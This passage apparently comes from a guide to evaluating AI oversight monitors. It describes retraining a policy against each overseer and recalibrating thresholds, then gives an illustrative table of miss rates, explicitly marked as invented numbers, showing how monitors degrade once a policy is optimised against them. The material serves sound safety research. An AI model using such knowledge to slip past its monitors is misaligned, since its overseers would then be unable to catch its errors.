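6. *Optimise the policy against each overseer and measure again.* Give every policy the same amount of training, label its new outputs and reset the thresholds, because the old ones may no longer give the same false-alarm rate.

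With invented numbers, the miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5% might be:

| Overseer | Familiar types of error | New types of error | After the policy trains against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 36% | 62% |
| Trained to differ | 18% | 35% | 60% |
| Stronger, with the same compute | 22% | 25% | 41% |

The overseer trained to differ looks like the best choice on familiar errors. On new errors and after optimisation, it is barely better than the control, so a developer with these results should use the stronger overseer. Training for difference would be worthwhile if the resulting overseer also beat the stronger one in the last two columns.
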